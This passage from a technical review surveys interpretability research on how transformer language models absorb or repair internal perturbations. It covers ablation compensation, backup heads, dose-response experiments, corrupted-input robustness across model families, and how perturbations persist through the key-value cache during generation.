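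Another part of the compensation came from a small number of MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net effect of 0.3x. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure". In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP, the single neuron in the last layer that compensated most often offset at least 10% of the effect of removing one head. The neurons that compensated most varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

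Anti-erasure fits the definition of absorption. Removing the head displaces the stream by −x along the direction that matters for the logit, and the neuron's change adds back 0.7x, which cancels 70% of that displacement. Repair through normalisation is different because it restores the logit without restoring the missing vector, so an experiment that measures only the logit can't distinguish the two.

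### Deleting or swapping whole layers

Lad and colleagues deleted a whole layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, and the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changes near the start and end of the stack did the most damage, and the first layer was indispensable in every model. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting. They interpret this as a sign that the order of some operations doesn't matter, though they say this needs more testing.

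These percentages measure only the total effect of a deletion, so they do not establish strong self-repair. A deleted layer may have contributed little to the prediction, leaving little to repair. The top-ranked token can also stay on top after a considerable drop in its score. If its score is 3 higher than the runner-up's and the deletion reduces that lead by 2, it still ranks first without any compensation. The results show that the output tolerates large removals in the middle of the stack, which is compatible with absorption, with a persisting internal difference, or with a layer that was unimportant for those tokens.

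### Two explanations of compensation

Later components might compensate because they switch on when something is missing. Alternatively, they might have been opposing the removed component all along, so that removing it also removes the opposition. McGrath and colleagues describe both possibilities with a toy model:

y = x + f(x, u)

The text supplies a signal u, the component writes x, which normally equals u, and f is the later response. In the erasure version, the later response cancels what the component writes, so f = −x. In the backup version, f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise.

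| Later response f | Component intact (x = u) | Half its output (x = u/2) | Component removed (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | −u/2 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | u | u |

In both rows, removing the component raises f by u, so y is unchanged. Measuring only that rise therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The middle column does, because erasure changes in proportion to the component's output, while the backup changes abruptly.

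The weights don't change during a run, so in a sense each component always computes the same function of its input. The dispute is about the shape of that function. A response proportional to the change in input is the same computation with a different input, whereas a response that stays flat and then jumps as the change grows is closer to reorganisation.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible backup mechanism, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do the task does it and marks it as complete. If that head is missing, the signal remains for a later head to act on. As the hypothesis predicts, some heads in GPT-2 Medium write less towards the answer when the experimenters add the head's own output to its input. But several well-known kinds of head don't seem to have backups.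 Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation creates states that no text may be able to produce, so some apparent repair could be a side effect of putting the model in a state it never encountered in training.

### Removal as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provided the equivalent of the table's middle column. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The verdict margin is the average logit of the tokens for the right answer minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong answer.

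In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two MLP neurons, the core, that produced much of the effect. Giving these neurons the values they have on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53–57%. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core accounts for more than half of the effect. This seems too high, since the swap reverses the core's signal as well as removing it. If the margin responds linearly, removal alone would reduce it by about half as much.

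They then varied the core's signal in steps. If a core neuron has activation a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner, let m be the midpoint and Δ the difference a(x′) − a(x). The dosed activation is

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. Lowering λ makes the perturbation larger, because λ measures the remaining signal.

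Every ablation corresponds to some value of λ. Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m is 4. Mean ablation, with a mean of 4, gives λ = 0 for both statements. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to zero, perturbs the two statements in opposite ways. It gives λ = −2 for the true statement, which is well past a complete reversal of the normal signal, and λ = +2 for the false one, which exaggerates the signal instead of removing it.

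Next, they measured what each of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons, with some directions from attention heads) contributed at each dose. The contribution E is the margin lost when the direction's activation is replaced by the one it has on the partner statement. A positive E supports the right verdict and a negative E opposes it. The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the direction's fixed coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

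A counterweight with own = +1 and γ = −2 contributes 1 − 2 = −1 in the normal run, so it works against the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes +1. A researcher who compared only these two runs would report that a component opposing the verdict had become a backup, although its contribution changes linearly with λ throughout. A component that switched on when the core fell below, say, a fifth of its normal signal could show the same −1 and +1. The two differ at λ = 0.5, where the counterweight contributes 0 and the switching component still contributes −1.

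### How well the law holds

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This split is weak evidence about models in general, because the experimenters chose directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong".

Qwen's strongest counterweight had fitted values of own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. Its fitted contribution rises from −2.95 in the normal run to −1.79 at λ = 0 and −0.63 at λ = −1. It opposes the verdict throughout this range, but the weaker opposition would still count as compensation in a removal experiment. In Gemma, one late neuron switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it. At λ = −1, it restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones.

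Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then tested new doses at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model, and the median error was within 9% of each direction's range. This is good evidence against sharp switching in the directions tested, because a switch would have produced a flat response followed by a jump.

This is weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear. The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve should predict them fairly well, and a quadratic curve reduced the squared error about sixfold. The figure of 68 also isn't a count of straight lines, because the test only checked whether the slope was zero.

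The design also hides some of the curvature in a direction's response. To get the replacement activation, the experimenters ran the partner statement with the mirror-image dose applied to its core, so any curvature that is the same for both statements cancels. For example, a neuron that responded to the square of the core's distance from the midpoint would have the same activation in both runs at every dose and would appear not to respond at all.

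A second test, in GPT-2 small, avoids this problem because its replacement activations came from undisturbed runs. It used the circuit in which Wang and colleagues had found the backup heads. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Ahmad and colleagues dosed two heads that copy the name and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the supposed backups. The strongest by far was a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. One of the other three had a clearly curved response. It received most of the core's signal through the suppressing head, and its response became nearly straight once the experimenters also controlled that head.

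### A standing response

Besides the shape of the curves, the evidence against active reorganisation includes the fact that many of the counterweights already opposed the verdict in normal runs, with no component removed. The strongest ones behaved similarly in the base versions of the four models, so fine-tuning didn't create them.

The weights also partly indicate which directions will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which each later direction reads the stream. The more closely the two aligned, the stronger the coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This alignment can be calculated without prompts or ablation, but it doesn't predict the sign or exact size of γ. It also correlates with a direction's contribution in normal runs about as well as it does with the coupling.

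A standing response could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. In resample ablation on true/false prompts, a substitute from a statement with the same truth value leaves λ near +1, and one from a statement with the opposite truth value moves it to about −1. The counterweight with own = +1 and γ = −2 would contribute about −1 in the first case and +3 in the second. These average to +1, the same as at λ = 0, but individual trials would look erratic even though the direction follows a fixed rule. The same could plausibly happen on ordinary text, where the substitutes vary even more, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat the earlier experiments to check.

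For these two tasks, a standing response explains compensation better than components that switch on. This claim is limited to true/false verdicts read at one token and one GPT-2 circuit, with λ between −1 and +1. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off and the line overpredicts them. Many zero ablations fall in that region, and deleting an entire layer is a far larger intervention than changing one or two neurons. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some component might be inactive in normal runs and respond only to a removal. Their results don't rule this out, and they could have missed such components because they selected directions by vocabulary.

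Normalisation is still a separate cause. It explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three strong counterweights they checked, but they had swapped the core's value rather than deleting it, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the state as deletion does. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

If opposition is a standing feature of these models, it should be visible when nobody intervenes. Patrawala and colleagues found this kind of opposition in five of seven model families, where a layer tends to write partly against the previous one. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averages about −0.2 and goes as low as −0.4. If both contributions have length 10, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer removes 2 of the 10 units that the first one wrote, and writes 9.8 units at right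 angles to them. Layers further apart do not oppose each other on average.

Models learn this opposition during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread. The MLPs seem to do most of the correcting, as in the plateau experiments, because their output points against both the preceding attention block and the previous MLP. Corrections are more frequent for numbers, line breaks and punctuation than for words like "sustainability", and they increase with the amount of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones, but they didn't test this directly.

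Their experiment scaled a layer's contribution up and down and, at the extreme, removed it completely. After this ablation, the next layer's output pointed slightly towards the missing vector, most strongly in early layers. The counterweight with own = +1 and γ = −2 also produces a response that is negative in the normal run, positive after removal and nearly linear in between. The resemblance is only suggestive, because one study measured a cosine and the other a verdict margin.

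Opposition between neighbours can't be the general cause of self-repair. It is absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, yet GPT-2 small still has backup heads, counterweights and activation plateaus.

### What this explains about injected vectors

Patrawala and colleagues changed only the size of a layer's existing output, and Ahmad and colleagues changed only the core's own signal. In both cases, later layers had trained with that signal present, which may not be true of a vector added from outside.

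Some injected vectors should meet the same opposition. If a vector overlaps with what the core writes, the counterweights will respond to it regardless of its source. It is less clear what happens to a random vector. In the Jacobian that Patrawala and colleagues computed for Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative, so the layer opposes perturbations in most directions. But how much a random vector shrinks also depends on the size of those eigenvalues and on what else the layer writes in response. If the layer cancels 10% of a vector of length 1 but adds a new component of length 0.5 at right angles to it, the difference between the runs grows to 1.03.

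Proportional opposition also can't produce an activation plateau on its own. A counterweight that offsets 70% of a small displacement offsets 70% of a large one, so the remaining difference grows steadily with the dose, without an edge. Saturation could create an edge. If the counterweight can offset at most 7 units, a displacement of 10 leaves 3, but a displacement of 20 leaves 13, more than four times as much. Both studies found that the response weakens at large doses, but they measured where this weakening begins for the model's own signals. That point may not match the angle at which a rotated state leaves its plateau.

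## How models differ in recovery

Most of the experiments so far tested one or a few models, and each experiment used its own layer, perturbation size and measure, so they can't show whether some models recover better than others. Comparing models requires running the same protocol on each. Researchers have done this both by perturbing hidden states and by corrupting the input text, for example with typos. Experimenters can choose the size and direction of a hidden-state perturbation, but the model's tokenizer and embeddings determine how many states a typo changes and by how much. The same typo is therefore a different perturbation in every model. A model may also recover from a typo by inferring the damaged word from the undamaged ones.

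### Rotating a few directions in ten models

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Nelson Guda tested ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda splits each hidden state into four perpendicular parts:

h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F

P is the part along the unembedding direction of the token the model goes on to predict. D covers the 2 to 12 directions in which the remainder varies most across a set of prompts, and S covers the next 4 to 16. F covers the remaining thousands of dimensions.

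Guda randomly rotated the D component about an eighth of the way up the stack, leaving it an average of 101.7° from its original orientation. On prompts with one-token answers, the angle had fallen to between 0.19° and 1.72° by the second-to-last layer in seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. These models are dense, meaning that every token uses all the weights. The angle at the same layer was 1.76° in GPT-OSS 20B, 4.30° in Mixtral 8×7B and 4.70° in GPT-OSS 120B. These three are mixtures of experts, in which a router picks a few of a layer's several MLPs for each token.

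Growth of the state may explain some of this recovery, but probably not all. The rotation moves a D component of length 1 by 1.55. If nothing cancelled this displacement, the component would have to become about 90 times as long to bring the angle down to 1°. Some of the displacement therefore probably left D, but later layers may have moved it into S or F, where it no longer affects the angle. Growth could also explain differences between models, since a roughly fivefold difference in growth could produce an angle of 1° in one model and 4.7° in another.

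Rotating D also had little effect on the output, changing the next-token predictions by a KL divergence of only about 0.05. When Guda scrambled F while keeping its length, the divergence averaged 2.8 across the ten models and ranged from 1.0 to 7.2. The recovery angles describe only D, so a model that restores D almost perfectly may still be badly disrupted by a change elsewhere in the state.

### Prompt sets and expert routing

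The prompts with one-token answers were 14 questions, each worded in 16 ways. Guda repeated the test on 84 much more varied prompts, including stories in several languages, code and legal text. The mixture-of-experts models again recovered least, and GPT-OSS 120B was still up to about 30° from its normal orientation. Guda concludes that these models recover less well as the input becomes more varied.

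Two prompt sets are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the perturbation differed between them. Guda fits D to each set, so D captures whatever distinguishes the prompts in that set. This is mostly wording for the 14 questions, which each appear in many wordings, but presumably language and kind of text for the varied prompts, so rotating D there may scramble more important information.

If expert routing had no effect on recovery, the chance of the three mixtures of experts taking the bottom three places would be 1 in 120. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because two of the three come from the same family and GPT-OSS 20B fell only 0.04° outside the range of the dense models. Comparing Mixtral with Mistral 7B is more informative, since the same company made both and their hidden states have the same 4,096 dimensions. Mixtral's remaining angle was at least 2.5 times as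 large as Mistral 7B's, though the two models also differ in total size and training.

Mixture-of-experts models could plausibly recover less well, because a perturbation that changes the router's choice sends the token through different weights. But *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) argues that using only a few experts filters out noise, and finds that mixtures of experts generalise better than a dense estimator when their input features are noisy. Both could be true if routing filters small perturbations and magnifies those large enough to change the choice of expert. Testing this would require recording the router's choices in the perturbed and unperturbed runs.

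### Noise at the first layer

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, added random noise to the hidden states at the first layer in models from six families. They set the noise to between 10% and 50% of the typical size of the numbers in the state, which makes the noise levels comparable across models. In every family, the cosine similarity between the noisy and clean runs fell in the early layers and generally rose again later.

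Growth of the state would produce the same rise, but it less easily explains why similarity recovered less on training text that a model had memorised than on other text. Chen and colleagues suggest that reciting memorised text depends on more sensitive pathways.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the noise changed the models' ability to continue training texts word for word. Within the OLMo families, more capable models were more robust. StarCoder, a family trained only on code, was the least robust, which they attribute to its narrow training. But StarCoder had memorised nearly 10% of the sampled sequences, more than any other family, so the noise may have had more memorised text to disrupt. The OLMo comparison is also confounded, because successive generations differ in data and training methods as well as capability.

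### Two patterns after corrupted input

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, corrupted school mathematics problems in six ways and followed the effect through five models. At each layer L, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and calculated the divergence

LRD(L) = 1 − cos( h̄_clean, h̄_noisy )

where h̄ is the averaged state. Averaging makes it possible to compare texts that split into different numbers of tokens, but tokens with very long states dominate the result. The table gives their recovery rate, which is the recovery fraction of this divergence from layer 0 to the last layer.

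| Corruption | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Scanning errors | 60.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Altered spacing | 43.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Swapped upper and lower case | 47.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Homophones | 56.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Speech-like errors | 34.5% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

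Labiosa and colleagues call Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B "spike-and-suppress" models because divergence is large in the early layers and then shrinks. They call the other three "late-accumulation" models because divergence builds up towards the output. Phi-3.5 and Mistral each had nearly the same profile on three benchmarks, so their profiles don't depend on the mathematics problems.

The division between absorption and reorganisation is not sharp. All five models recovered at least a third of the divergence caused by homophones, so the pattern depends on the corruption as well as the model. Qwen2.5-7B's divergence spikes early and fades before the late build-up, and Gemma's rises again near the end.

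Even Phi-3.5 and Gemma recovered only partly. The divergence is measured as 1 − cos, which for small angles grows with the square of the angle, so removing 60% of it shrinks the angle by only 37%, and removing 21% shrinks it by 11%. In Guda's experiment, by contrast, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models all brought the rotated component back to within 2° of normal. A model family can therefore recover almost completely under one protocol and hardly at all under another, and neither result measures a general capacity for absorption.

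The near-zero rates are also hard to interpret. Averaged over the six corruptions, Llama-3-8B's divergence was 5.29 times as large in the deepest third of the layers as in the shallowest third. Growth that large should make the recovery rate strongly negative, unless the divergence at layer 0 was much higher than in the layers just after it or the calculation counted growth as zero. The ratio of late-layer to early-layer divergence describes these models better.

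### Accumulation increases with size

Labiosa and colleagues used that ratio to compare models of different sizes within a family. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion, with increases for every type of corruption. The two smaller models both have 28 layers, so the first increase can't come from additional layers.

The ratio rose from 2.08 in Llama 3.2 1B to 5.29 in Llama 3 8B. This is weaker evidence because the models belong to different releases and the smaller one has so few layers that each third covers only five or six.

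A higher ratio could mean less divergence in the early layers instead of more in the late ones. If late divergence does increase, the boundaries between stable regions may contribute. Janiak and colleagues found that these are sharper in larger models, so a corruption that pushes a state across one may displace later states further.

### Llama diverges more and loses fewer answers

Labiosa and colleagues also tested three further corruptions on Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B: inserted letters, swapped letters and slips to a neighbouring key.

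| | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at the last layer | 0.016–0.023 | 0.066–0.105 |
| Equivalent angle | 10–12° | 21–27° |
| Correct answers that stayed correct | 60–72% | 87–90% |

Llama's internal states ended up much further from normal than the other model's, but Llama kept far more of its correct answers. Ranking the two models by internal recovery would therefore wrongly show Llama as the less robust one.

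The models weren't perfectly matched, since Llama has about twice as many parameters as Phi-3.5. Each model's score also covers only the problems it solved without corruption. Phi-3.5 solved 85.4% of the problems and Llama 78.4%, so Phi-3.5's set may include harder ones. If Phi-3.5 failed all of those extra problems after corruption, they would account for about 8 points of the gap, which is at least 15 points.

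The result fits the proof by Hu and colleagues that the size of a difference doesn't determine whether the answer changes. Llama's divergence may lie mostly in directions that don't affect the answer. The measure also averages over all tokens, although only some may matter for the solution.

Within a single model, divergence is somewhat related to failure. In Phi-3.5, problems the model got wrong had about the same divergence as the others through the first 15 layers for most corruptions. In the last few layers, their divergence was typically higher by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate difference that leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups.

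### Where the damage is largest and where repair works

Labiosa and colleagues tested whether the layer with the most divergence is the best place to fix a corruption. They compared the divergence at each layer with two other measures.

The first was activation patching, in which they replaced the hidden state at one layer of the corrupted run with the state from the clean run and counted how many wrong answers this corrected. Patching worked best in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. As a check, they also patched every layer at once and treated a model's results as reliable only if this restored at least 80% of the answers. Of the five models, only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B passed.

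Across layers, divergence and patching success had rank correlations of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B. Labiosa and colleagues caution that neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation has an effective sample size of only about three to five. They nevertheless report p < 0.001, which is implausible because even a perfect ranking of five independent points has a p-value of 0.017. The negative correlation in Phi-3.5 is also puzzling, because divergence is supposed to be highest in the early layers, where patching also works best, so the correlation should be positive.

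For the other measure, they trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, to correct the effects of corruption in a few layers at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | −12.2 (later rerun) |
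| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Deepest four or five | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

The deepest layers were the best place for adapters only in that adapters did no harm there. Labiosa and colleagues attribute the damage elsewhere to "cascade disruption", in which an adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, even when the text is clean. They confirmed that earlier adapters cause more total divergence on clean text. But adapters in the middle layers lowered accuracy more than adapters in layers 0 to 4, so the amount of disruption can't fully explain the damage.

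The paper also concludes that the layers its diagnostics identify are the most damaging places for adapters in every model it could assess. The Phi-3.5 results don't support this, because patching identified layers 1 to 8 but the most damaging adapters were in layers 10 to 14. The more modest finding, that the three measures peak at different layers, is better supported. So neither a large divergence nor successful patching is enough to identify a good place for a permanent repair.

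### Localised, distributed and entangled failures

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) altered 677 school mathematics problems in ways that should not matter, either replacing the characters' names or reformatting the numbers, for example by writing "$5" as "5 dollars". For 60 failures per model, they then patched in the hidden states from the original problem at the tokens where the two versions differed, one layer at a time.

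| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that became wrong, as a share of pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Failures that patching corrected | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Failures corrected by deleting an MLP's output | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Category | Distributed | Localised | Entangled |

A model's failures count as localised if patching corrects more than half of them. If patching corrects less than a tenth, the failures count as distributed if deleting attention outputs corrects more of them than deleting MLP outputs does, and as entangled if deleting MLP outputs corrects more.

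The distinction between distributed and entangled failures is weak. In Mistral, deleting attention outputs corrected 27 of 60 failures and deleting MLP outputs corrected 21. In Qwen, the numbers were 24 and 29, also out of 60. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Llama's failures may not be very localised. On average, deleting the MLP output at any one of about five layers was enough to correct a failure. If the problem were in one place, deletions at so many layers shouldn't help. Llama may instead have been close enough to the right answer in many of these cases that various disturbances could correct the output.

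The low patching scores for Mistral and Qwen may have another cause. When Labiosa and colleagues patched every layer at once, they restored only 67% of the answers in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in a later version of Mistral-7B. Patching may therefore be less reliable in the two models whose failures Han and colleagues classify as distributed and entangled.

Han and colleagues tested whether the categories were useful in practice by trying to repair the failures. Adding a correction vector to the hidden states fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Llama's failures may be easier to repair, either because they are localised or because they are marginal.

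All three models belong to the late-accumulation group, so the way divergence builds up across layers doesn't determine which of these categories a model falls into. Han and colleagues also converted each layer's state into an early prediction and measured how often the gap between the two versions' predictions widened from one layer to the next. In every model, the gap widened more often in failures than in stable cases. Mistral had the highest average and Qwen the lowest, the same order as their failure rates. This measure agrees better with the models' answers than the divergence of averaged states does, perhaps because it is based on predictions, but three models are too few to establish that.

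Failure rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. Llama-3-8B lost 10–13% of its correct answers after letter-level errors in one study, while harmless rewording produced a failure in a third of the pairs in another study. The evaluation procedure may account for some of the difference. Labiosa and colleagues found that one of their trained adapters seemed to raise Phi-3.5's accuracy by 7.3 points when they cut answers off after 100 tokens, but lowered it by 3.5 points when they allowed longer answers.

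### Opposition between neighbouring layers does not predict recovery

Models in which each layer opposes the previous one did not consistently recover best, as they should if this correction is how models absorb perturbations. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma all have this opposition, but only Gemma recovered, while the other three accumulated divergence. Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in GPT-2 or Phi, yet Phi-3.5 recovered from corrupted input as well as or better than the other four models in Labiosa and colleagues' experiment.

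Opposition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery from corrupted text. It might still help with perturbations of hidden states. All seven dense models that restored Guda's rotated component come from families with the opposition, but Guda didn't test Phi or GPT-2, so there is no comparison with models that lack it. The opposition responds mainly to what the previous layer just wrote. A typo changes the states from the embedding onwards, so every layer receives different input and writes something different. The next layer may oppose that output without bringing it closer to the output on clean text.

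### What could cause the differences

Labiosa and colleagues tested one model from each family, so any difference between the models could come from architecture, training data or training method. Gemma was also the only base model, while the other four were further trained to follow instructions. Gemma 2's extra normalisation of each block's output might help contain divergence, but it can't explain recovery in Phi-3.5, which follows the Llama design more closely.

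Size doesn't explain which models recover, since Phi-3.5 and Gemma were the smallest and largest of the five, with 3.8 and 9 billion parameters. Within Qwen2.5, larger models do show stronger late accumulation, and this is the best-controlled comparison because the models share a family. This doesn't mean that larger models are less robust, because a model with stronger accumulation can lose fewer answers.

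Dropout may explain some of the differences in recovery, because it exposes a model to random disturbances during training. Patrawala and colleagues suggest it as a reason why Phi and GPT-2 lack opposition between layers, since the Phi-3 architecture includes dropout after each attention and MLP block. But dropout has no effect if its rate is set to zero. It also wouldn't explain Gemma's recovery unless Gemma was trained in a similar way. Nobody has run these tests on language models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

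Which of two model families looks more robust can depend on whether robustness is measured by the loss after a perturbation or by the increase in loss. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared four sizes of GPT-2 with two of Qwen2.5. GPT-2's loss was 0.592 higher than Qwen's on clean text and 0.438 higher after 5% of tokens were replaced at random, so the replacements raised GPT-2's loss by 0.154 less. When tokens were shuffled instead, GPT-2's loss rose more than Qwen's. Chan and colleagues conclude that neither family is uniformly more robust, and they note that differences in tokenizers, size and training make the comparison harder to interpret.

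Training is the only candidate cause that these studies changed while keeping the architecture fixed. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models could often continue a sequence correctly after some numbers had been corrupted, despite training only on clean sequences. Because these models have no MLPs, this kind of recovery doesn't require them, even though MLPs do most of the correcting in the plateau experiments. A regular sequence contains enough redundant information for attention alone to make up for the corrupted numbers.

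Garg and Beck then trained a ten-layer version further on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Afterwards, it fell that far only at 90% corruption, while accuracy on clean sequences barely changed (from 99.9% to 99.7%). Training with 90% corruption reduced clean accuracy to 60%. Similar training generally made Llama-3-8B more robust too, but the gains were smaller on some tasks and no single level of corruption worked best. These results are direct evidence that training affects how well a model copes with corrupted input. In the small model, the later layers' response to corruption also became more nearly linear. This shows a change in how the model processes the perturbation, but not that its hidden states return closer to normal.

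## Perturbations carried forward during text generation

Even when a perturbation barely affects the token where a researcher makes it, it can change the text hundreds of tokens later.

### How a perturbation reaches later tokens

In each layer, attention computes a key and a value from every token's state. The key affects how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information passed to them. The model stores both in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the cache and the incoming token together determine the scores for the next token. A perturbation that has ended can therefore influence later tokens only through the keys and values it altered or through a token it changed. In many steering experiments,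 the researcher also reapplies the perturbation at every step.

The key-value cache can carry a perturbation forward only if the perturbation occurs before the last layer. A change to the state after layer 20 alters that token's keys and values from layer 21 upwards. A change after the last layer alters none of them, so it can have a lasting effect only by changing which token the model emits. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit persists only if it affects a key or value that later steps read.

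While the two runs emit the same tokens, each new token enters the first layer with the same state in both. *KVFocus* (2026), a study of cache reuse, gives a bound on the difference that builds up from there:

‖δ_{ℓ+1}‖ ≤ β_ℓ ‖δ_ℓ‖ + ψ_ℓ E_ℓ, with δ_0 = 0

Here δ_ℓ is the difference between the new token's states at layer ℓ, and E_ℓ is the difference between the caches that this layer reads. The constants β_ℓ and ψ_ℓ limit how strongly the layer responds to each. If the caches are identical, δ_ℓ stays at zero at every layer. Otherwise, every layer can introduce some of the old perturbation into the new token.

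In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that a perturbation in Qwen3-4B could change a later token after the perturbation had been removed. They asked the model for a number between 1 and 30 and raised the activation of one MLP neuron at the last position before the answer. They removed the edit before the model processed the first digit. The unedited run answered 17 and the edited run answered 15. Both runs began with "1", so the visible text was identical when the model chose the second digit, and only the cache could have carried the difference. Copying selected keys and values between the runs accounted for part of the effect. Replacing the output of a single attention head while the model processed the "1" restored the answer 17.

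Huang and Liu selected this example because the answer switched, and the choice between answers was close. On a new prompt, the same neuron still shifted the probabilities, but the answer remained 17, so the persisting effect could not be seen from the text alone.

### Same text or own text

After token branching, the runs differ in both their caches and their text. Suppose a perturbation makes a model recommend a dog instead of a cat, and a researcher then measures how likely the next sentence is to mention walks. Four runs can separate the two influences:

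| | Continues from "cat" | Continues from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean cache** | 5% | 70% |
| **Perturbed cache** | 6% | 71% |

If each run writes its own text, the researcher compares 5% with 71%, which measures how much the perturbation changed the model's behaviour. If both runs must continue from "cat", the researcher compares 5% with 6%, which measures how much of that change the stored states carry by themselves. Here the stored states have almost recovered, but the recommendation is different. The clean run that continues from "dog" confirms that the changed word explains nearly all of the effect.

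Many steering experiments lack this last run. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models for only one or five tokens, starting at the end of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. When steered at a single token, OLMo 3 7B began its reply to a request for drug synthesis instructions with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Brief steering also influenced whether models boxed the final answer to a mathematics problem, even though they wrote out their reasoning first.

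The cache could in principle carry such an effect. Zhu and Zhu calculate how strongly to steer one token j to imitate weaker steering, of strength λ, over a set S of tokens:

β* = λ · (Σ_{i∈S} a_i) / a_j

where a_i is the attention that a later token pays to token i. If the set receives 40% of the attention and token j receives 5%, j needs eight times the strength. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, but in OLMo 3 7B this strength gave the smallest average error of those tested. The formula covers one attention head with the text held fixed, whereas the behavioural tests let the model write freely. A model might also carry the effect in its text, for example by mentioning the required format while reasoning. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish the two routes.

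### Identical text, then a sudden split

Jaca and colleagues followed much smaller perturbations through long answers. They added random vectors with lengths between 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the embeddings of the prompt, which are the states that enter the first layer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B then answered with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so random sampling couldn't cause differences between answers.

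In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text for a while and then split suddenly. Before the split, the perturbation was visible only in the hidden states, and the distance between them sometimes shrank. The distance jumped at the first different token and soon levelled off.

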